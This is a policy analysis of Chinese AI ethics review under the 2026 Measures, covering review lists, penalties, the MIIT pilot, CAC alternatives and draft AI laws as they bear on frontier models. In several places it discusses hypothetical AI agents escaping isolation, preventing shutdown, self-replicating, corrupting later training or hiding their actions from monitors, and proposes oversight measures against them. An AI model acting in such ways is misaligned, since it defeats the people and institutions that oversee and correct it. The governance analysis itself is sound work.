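Researchers often measure the progress of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length was doubling every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

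With a doubling time of four months, the growth over a period of *m* months is 2 to the power of *m*/4:

- six months: 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8
- twelve months: 2^3 = 8

If the best agents could complete two-hour tasks when a committee approved a project, they could complete tasks of nearly six hours by the first follow-up if the project is listed, or 16 hours if it is unlisted. The committee's information may also be older than its decision. In the example above, the experts read an application that the first committee had accepted on 1 March, and the next scheduled review could be on 6 November. In those slightly more than eight months, the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow about fourfold.

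These numbers describe the best models from many companies, so they cannot be used to predict what will happen inside one project. If a developer stopped training a hospital system in March, the system might be no more capable a year later. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger, since an agent that can work on a spreadsheet for 16 hours may be harmless. The calculation matters most for a laboratory that keeps training the same model or repeatedly replaces the model inside an approved agent, because its project could go through several generations of models in 12 months.

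Follow-up reviews are arguably only a backstop, because the project leader must report changes in risk promptly. If tests in June showed that an agent could escape its isolated environment, the company would not be allowed to wait until November to tell the committee.

This answer holds only if the developer finds the dangerous ability and is willing to report it. The Measures also do not define "promptly", set a deadline for the committee's response or require the company to pause work while it waits.

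For a listed project, a major change in risk leads to another first review and another panel, which could together take 60 days. At the same rate of growth, task length would increase by about 41% in that time. The committee can avoid this problem by suspending the project as soon as it receives the report, but suspension is not automatic.

Chinese ethics review has a faster procedure for public emergencies. A committee should generally finish within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if the project then goes to expert re-review. The procedure is mainly meant to let urgent research start, for example during an epidemic, and the 2023 Measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to lower standards. A committee could set a similar deadline for handling reports that an AI model has dangerous abilities, though no rule requires this.

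### What the government can see

The national science and technology ethics platform gives officials a record of listed projects and the committees that review them. Companies must register a committee, along with its members and working rules, within 30 days of setting it up. Under the 2026 Measures, MOST and the other departments share the information about AI.

Projects are registered after approval, so officials cannot prevent work from starting by withholding registration. They could still use the platform to find weak committees. If a company registered five listed projects in a year and its committee had no member with AI safety experience, a provincial authority would have good reason to ask questions.

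Companies do not have to individually register projects that are not on the re-review list, so the government may learn of them only from the committee's yearly report, due by 31 March. A frontier model that is not on the list could therefore be approved and released between two reports.

成都商报 reports that MIIT plans to monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and develop a database of security vulnerabilities in AI products, which may give it another source of information. If a vulnerability report showed that a widely used agent could escape its limits, MIIT could alert the relevant committee long before the next follow-up. Xin did not describe any such link between these plans and ethics review.

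### Penalties

The 2026 Measures set no fines. Article 32 instead refers to four named laws and to "other relevant laws, regulations, and provisions". Each law covers different conduct, so the possible penalty depends more on what else the company did wrong than on how dangerous the model is.

| Law | Main penalties | When they would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | In serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; suspension of business | The developer mishandled personal information, for instance in training data |
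| Data Security Law | Up to 10 million yuan and suspension of business for the gravest breaches | The developer endangered national security by breaking the rules on core state data; lesser failures bring smaller fines |
| Cybersecurity Law | Up to 10 million yuan since January 2026 | A network operator's security failures had especially serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure |
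| Science and Technology Progress Law | An order to correct the violation; an end to projects with public money or illegal income; a temporary ban from publicly funded research | The research or its use violated science and technology ethics |

The last law fits ethics review best because it covers unethical research directly. Suppose a private laboratory trains a listed agent with its own money and never applies for expert re-review. It has no public grant to lose, and it may not have mishandled any data. Officials could order it to correct the violation, which would probably mean stopping until the project had passed both reviews. In a serious case they could also name the laboratory publicly and impose further penalties, for which the law again refers to other legislation.

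An order to stop would cost a large company far more than most of the fines. But officials would first have to discover the violation, and the 2023 Measures give the company the main responsibility for investigating its own staff. If the company or its leaders are suspected, the department above it investigates. A private company would often have no such department, in which case the provincial science and technology authority investigates. Anyone may report a violation to the company or the authorities, but the Measures offer whistle-blowers no specific protection.

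An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, Article 20, but did not change this arrangement. The article promises state support for AI research, data and computing power, as well as better ethics guidelines and stronger risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that it belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and that it creates no new binding duties for developers. A company that ignored its ethics committee would therefore not break Article 20.

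Courts also rely on laws not written specifically for AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, on the stated premise that China has no dedicated AI law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*, the guidance has 24 articles explaining how to apply existing laws to matters such as copyright, voice cloning and accidents with self-driving cars. A court could use such laws to compensate someone after an accident, but this would be little help against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

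### The 2026 pilot

MIIT's pilot programme was the first organised attempt to put the 2026 Measures into practice. It was due to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes it as requiring companies and research institutions to conduct reviews across key industries. Each participating province nominated one or two cities. SESEC groups their work into four tasks:

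1. Provinces refine their review rules, and cities improve coordination between departments.
2. Organisations set up ethics committees and service centres.
3. Cities try out the review procedure on real AI projects, and provincial authorities organise expert re-reviews.
4. Officials build a network at three levels of government to share information, report risks and give early warnings.

The third task is the most useful for judging the system. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-reviews during the six months, and the results were to inform changes to the re-review list. Three cases can reveal practical problems, such as unclear forms or missing expertise. They would provide little evidence about frontier AI unless one involved a frontier model, which the pilot's published tasks do not require.

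MIIT planned to monitor progress every month and collect a summary report from each city. Regions that did well would receive public recognition, preferential policies and funding. SESEC does not report how MIIT would measure success. If MIIT counted completed reviews, cities would have a reason to choose simple projects and approve them quickly. If it also gave credit for finding serious risks, that could partly offset a province's interest in protecting local companies.

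The latest official statement about the pilot came from Xin at the August press conference. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports only that multiple cities were carrying out ethics reviews and related services. Xin did not say how many projects had been reviewed, approved or refused. MIIT does not appear to have published any results since.

### Known delays and refusals

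Ethics review is not publicly known to have delayed or rejected any Chinese frontier model. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, the company announced the delay itself, and reports of it did not mention an ethics committee.

The lack of known refusals is only weak evidence that committees approve everything. The 2023 Measures require organisations to publish their review system and procedures, but not their decisions. A company whose committee had stopped a training run would have little reason to tell competitors or investors. Committees may also have changed projects without refusing them, for instance by sending an application back for better safeguards.

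No published decision, whether an approval or a refusal, shows an ethics committee or expert panel examining a frontier model for loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The rules include the power to stop such a project, but no public case has tested it.

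## What would have to change, and whether another body should do it

Ethics committees can already stop a dangerous project. But no rule reliably sends frontier models to outside experts, and those experts would have little test evidence to judge. Officials could fix part of this under the present rules, but the rest would take amendments, new standards or a national law. Other Chinese bodies are already working on the same risks. Few of the designs below have a named sponsor. The others are inferences from the rules.

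### A list item based on capability

Article 21 of the 2026 Measures lets MIIT and MOST adjust the re-review list. Adding an item would be the smallest change, because the rest of the Measures could stay as they are. MIIT planned to use the results of its 2026 pilot to revise the list, but neither ministry appears to have published a new version by early December.

The autonomy item on the present list depends on where people will use a system. A new item could depend on what the system can do. No ministry or named author has published such an item, so this wording is only an illustration:

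> Research and development of AI models or agents, whatever their intended application, if:
>
> 1. the planned training will use at least 10^26 calculations;
> 2. an earlier model from the same developer reached the warning level for an ability named below; or
> 3. the model reaches such a level during the project.
>
> The abilities are escaping isolation or preventing shutdown; self-replication; carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human help; substantially helping a non-expert obtain a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon; and conducting AI research without human direction.

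The compute figure comes from the draft export rules of October 2026. The abilities come from the Beijing red lines and the risk areas in the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. That framework's yellow lines could serve as warning levels.

A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, which makes the first condition easy to apply. But compute is a rough guide to danger. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

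calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. If the Chengdu company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, it would use about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 calculations. That is less than a fifth of the threshold, but the model might still be very good at hacking. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover this model, along with many harmless ones. If the company's previous model was already good at hacking, the second condition would cover the new one while including fewer harmless models.

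| Project | Expert re-review now | With the illustrative item |
|---|---|---|
| General model using 2 × 10^26 calculations | Uncertain | Yes, before training |
| The Chengdu model, if its predecessor was below every warning level | Uncertain | Only if a test reveals a listed ability |
| Internal agent that automates AI research | Disputed | Yes, once it or its predecessor can do research without direction |
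| Coding agent that testers find can escape isolation | Disputed | Yes, from the date of the finding |
| Protein model from the Guangzhou institute | No | Only if a test shows substantial help with a weapon |

Newcomers could avoid the first two conditions. A start-up with no earlier model could take another company's open-weight model and remove its safeguards with very little compute. The ministries could extend the second condition to borrowed models, but then a hospital that adapted a strong open model to schedule appointments would need an expert panel too.

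A developer can avoid the third condition by not testing, which is a worse flaw. Article 21 covers the list, so the ministries would probably have to require the tests elsewhere, either by amending the application file in Article 12 or through the risk assessment standard that CAICT and CESI plan to write. They would also have to stop developers of registered chatbots from using Article 26 to skip the new item.

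The burden would be moderate. If ten laboratories each started three listed projects a year, the authorities would need 30 panels of about seven people each, or about 210 seats. The same specialists could fill many of those seats, but each project could wait 30 days or more for an answer.

### Larger changes to ethics review

Four further changes would deal with problems that a new list item cannot solve.

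| Change | What it would fix | Legal step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national panel for frontier models | Uneven expertise between provinces, and provinces' interest in local companies | Amend the Measures, which send private companies to provincial authorities | A national queue for a small pool of experts |
| Service centres that test models | Reviewers' dependence on documents the developer wrote | A standard for centres, with supervisors who enforce it | Computers, secure facilities and specialist staff |
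| A link to the Framework's risk grades | The lack of shared thresholds | A formal grading standard, then a list item that cites it | Time for two groups of departments to agree |
| Coverage of internal use | Agents that work inside a laboratory without review | Amend Article 2, or start with provincial rules | More records and reviews for ordinary research |

A national panel would come closest to the independent expert approval that scientists suggested in Venice. Unlike provincial panels, it could also be empowered to approve training on condition that the developer returns with test results before publishing the weights. But moving the decision to Beijing would not make it impartial, because MIIT promotes the AI industry as well as supervising it, and many of the best-qualified experts work for or with the laboratories. Having MIIT, MOST and the CAC jointly appoint the panel would help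 a little. Provinces could also start without an amendment by choosing their experts from a shared national roster.

Only one of these changes, CAICT's proposed service centre for testing, has an institution preparing to carry it out. The rules bar one centre from doing both reviews of a project. If CAICT were the only centre able to test a frontier model and did the first review, the re-review would go to people who could not repeat its tests. China would therefore need at least two centres able to test frontier models. The authority should also assign the centre, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

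Linking re-review to the Framework's grades would let TC260 revise the thresholds every year without any change to the Measures. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 of the Framework already listed ethical reviews as well as classification and grading by sector among its governance measures. The link would help with models in training only if a high level of intelligence were enough for a high grade, whatever the system's application and scale. MIIT would also have to accept that a committee guided by the CAC decides which projects MIIT's experts review.

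The case for covering internal use rests on risks that Clymer and colleagues described, such as an agent corrupting the next model's training. Chongqing's 2024 guideline already extends review to the use of AI, so another province could copy it. Officials could limit the rule to models that exceed a warning level and can change training code or access the weights, since covering every programmer's assistant would be unworkable.

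Even then, a committee vote every six months is a poor way to supervise an agent that acts thousands of times a day. Anthropic has advocated independent monitors inside AI companies, and The Standard reports that China has not proposed this. But an ethics committee is already inside the company, and it could give one outside member permanent access to the agents' logs and the right to pause the agents until the committee meets.

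### Doubts among China's AI ethicists

The most detailed recent statement from the AI ethics community is sceptical of a wider ethics review, which that community might be expected to support. Two Fudan University centres released the statement, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, at a World AI Conference forum in July 2026. In it, 杨 and colleagues argue that ethics is weak by nature because its principles lack binding force. Governments, institutions and engineers have tried to strengthen it by turning principles into laws, procedures and code. The Chinese abstract states that these methods cannot cope with superintelligence. The English edition, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), says more mildly that they cannot do so "alone".

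杨 and colleagues call it a misunderstanding to equate governing AI throughout its life cycle with putting the whole life cycle under ethics review. They add that governance by stages struggles with models and agents that keep changing and move between settings, and that its tools easily turn into "纸面合规" (paper compliance). An example would be a committee that collected six reports on a model without running a test.

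Their comments on triggers are more useful to a reformer. They consider application scenarios a necessary starting point, but object that real risks emerge in ways nobody can classify beforehand. This is a good criticism of the autonomy item, although they don't mention it. They see advantages in matching the rules to a system's abilities, but warn that the boundaries between ability levels are blurred and that risk can jump suddenly. Setting a warning level well below the dangerous one would reduce that problem but not remove it.

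The Fudan paper proposes replacing conventional risk management with "intelligent contracts" between people and AI. Software would monitor for ethical friction, suspend any conflict that arose and pass it to people to settle. It would represent conflicts using a four-valued logic, which in its usual form lets a statement be true, false, both or neither. An "ethicist AI" would implement the scheme.

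This is much further from a working procedure than anything in the Measures. It also depends on the software detecting the conflict, which an agent that hides its actions would try to prevent. The main example in the argument for a new theory of risk is a lawsuit over the death of a man who had become emotionally attached to Google's Gemini. That case concerns dependence on a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about systems that escape control.

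The report also groups value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, with privacy as an issue that engineering can largely handle. This gives little support for assigning it to ethics committees. One report does not represent the views of all Chinese ethicists. But one of its advisers, Fan Kefeng, works at CESI, which plans to help write the ethics review standards, so the report's warning about paper compliance may reach the people drafting them.

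### The CAC's alternatives

The CAC has shown more public concern about loss of control than the departments that lead ethics review. Wang Lihong's warning of September 2026 is one example. Outlook India reports that the CAC's website has also carried an expert interpretation that explained the Framework's principle on loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose".

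The CAC has also held up product launches. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed releasing chatbots for months while it finalised its rules on generative AI, according to Outlook India. The delay came from unfinished rules and does not show that the CAC had found a dangerous model. No ethics committee is publicly known to have done anything comparable.

The simplest alternative to ethics review is the security assessment that the CAC already requires for registration. As Ng suggested in 2024, regulators could add tests for weapons knowledge and deception to the report that companies submit. TC260 would have to revise the national standard behind the assessment, and someone would have to pay for tests that are much harder to run than a set of political questions. An outside regulator would then decide on each submission, which doesn't happen for most projects under ethics review. But the assessment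 applies to public services, so it comes after training and doesn't cover models that only a company's own engineers use.

The CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT jointly issued a policy on agents in May 2026 that concerns behaviour more directly. According to The Standard, it requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. These are sensible aims for the chemical-plant system, where an engineer can overrule the agent. They offer less protection in an AI laboratory, where the user with the final say may be a researcher who wants the agent to work overnight without interruption.

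The policy's legal force is less clear. The Standard calls its contents rules, while Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* calls it policy guidance. Press accounts do not describe an approval that a developer must obtain before starting work. For the policy to replace expert re-review, the three departments would have to add such an approval and a body to grant it.

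A mandatory national standard could turn some of these aims into tests. 人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the Standardization Administration has approved the drafting of basic safety requirements for agent applications. The CAC will administer the standard, and China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, are leading the drafting. The drafters intend to convert broad safety red lines into testable requirements, and regulators could use the test results to decide which products to allow on the market.

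Problems such as uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and drift from the user's intention prompted the standard. Once in force, it would bind companies in a way the Framework does not. Every provider of a public agent would have to pay for testing, including small companies whose agents only book restaurants. The standard's main limitation here is its focus on agents offered to the public. A laboratory's internal research agent would probably fall outside it, as it does outside registration.

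A related national standard on how agents connect gives them digital identities, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). An identity would help investigators find out whose agent had damaged a system, but it would not help much if the agent had copied itself without its identity.

### The safety association and the new world organisation

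CnAISDA has the connections to take part in frontier oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI Action Summit. It could bring Chinese experts together and compare testing methods with institutes abroad. But Chinese developers could ignore its advice. To oversee them, it would need a government mandate, access to unreleased models and money for a testing staff. It would also have to judge companies and institutes that its own leaders work with.

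CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish the organisation on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). If Geopolitechs is right, CnAISDA could turn to domestic testing or fade. The new organisation is a poor substitute for a domestic reviewer, since governments seldom let an international body inspect their companies' most valuable unreleased products.

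### A national AI law

Only a law could give any of these bodies the full set of powers: a duty to test, access to internal models, authority to order a stop, and penalties that do not depend on a data breach. China has no such law, but legal scholars have drafted several. Concordia AI counts three drafting groups as of April 2026, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University.

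The first two drafts are about 30 pages each and try to cover the whole field. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. Scholars at Zhejiang University have also written a draft. Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in October.

The Nanjing draft bans uses that harm national security or support terrorism. Its high-risk category covers activities affecting life and safety, critical infrastructure, and systems whose abilities may cause systemic risk, including automated decision-making, social mobilisation and large-scale dissemination. These abilities resemble the present re-review list more than the Beijing red lines, so regulators would still have to add self-replication and autonomous hacking.

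Another expert draft would strengthen ethics review itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that the draft's updated text widened the scope of ethics reviews and added protection for whistle-blowers. The whistle-blower protection could matter more for frontier AI, because an engineer may be the only person able to expose a test result that a company has hidden.

Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against legislating now, on the grounds that a law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. One said conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". Rigidity is a strong argument against writing a compute threshold into a statute, but a weak one against a short law that gives a named authority the power to set and revise thresholds.

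Some scholars prefer to spread AI rules across existing laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes essays by Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of one of the expert proposals. She argued that China's approach was evolving rather than stalling, and suggested adding AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. This works well where AI is used in an activity that a law already governs, but no existing law governs the training of a general model, so frontier AI would be the hardest to cover this way.

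Officials have since signalled a move towards a broader law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published the day after the economic planning agency's 3 November briefing, reports that China will speed up "基础性综合性" (basic and comprehensive) AI legislation. The phrase does not settle the scholars' disagreement, since "basic" suits the Nanjing model and "comprehensive" suits the longer drafts. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, prefers a tailored approach.

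The laws Xinhua listed when lawmakers closed their session on 6 November did not include an AI law. The new digital plan for 2026–2030 promises broader AI legislation, but it also sets a target of more than 90% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2030, up from 40% in 2025. Lawmakers working towards that target may be wary of a clause that could halt a leading laboratory's training run. Waiting for a law would also leave the present gaps open for an unknown time.

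### Dividing the work between the ministries

The departments that can stop a project earliest are different from those writing the most detailed account of frontier risks. MIIT and MOST run the ethics rules, which apply before training begins. The CAC guides the Framework, but the CAC's strongest controls apply when a company offers something to the public.

This division gives each side a reason to build its own system. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has avoided new binding laws since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that another department, the National Data Administration, published draft rules in November 2026 asking AI companies to control risks in their models' outputs. Under the draft, a company that had taken reasonable measures could use that to reduce its legal liability. The ministries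 could offer similar credit to developers that submit to independent testing, which might persuade companies to accept testing where an order would not.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support for the planned talks between the United States and China "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate and authorise the next step. Domestic oversight could have the same weakness if responsibilities remain scattered. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi made his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina doubts that this shows concern about AI systems whose own goals conflict with people's. Even if it did, someone would still have to decide whether MIIT or the CAC should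 test a model.

The two sides share people and procedures. The CAC co-issued the 2026 Measures, and MIIT co-issued the agent policy. CESI works on standards for both sides. CNCERT, another drafter of the agent standard, organised work on version 2.0 of the Framework.

The regulation of humanoid robots offers a precedent for turning ethical guidance into binding rules. MOST issued ethical guidelines for robot research in 2026, and MIIT then drafted mandatory national standards that partly echo them, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. The draft includes a one-click switch that turns off only a robot's emotional modes. The two ministries could follow the same steps for frontier models, starting with a MOST guideline on dangerous-capability evaluations. The robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the robot standards, so MIIT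 would need to prevent frontier laboratories from setting their own pass marks.

In a workable division, TC260 would set thresholds, at least two independent centres would run tests, and an expert panel under MIIT and MOST would decide whether a model may be trained or released. The CAC could then refuse to register a public service unless its developer proved that the model had passed ethics review. This would back the review with a sanction companies already take seriously, and would require only one more document in the registration file.

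MIIT would have to pursue this under a new minister, since lawmakers removed Li Lecheng from the post on 6 November. The arrangement would also leave internal models to ethics review alone, so the ministries would still depend on the developer's own committee to tell them that such a project exists.
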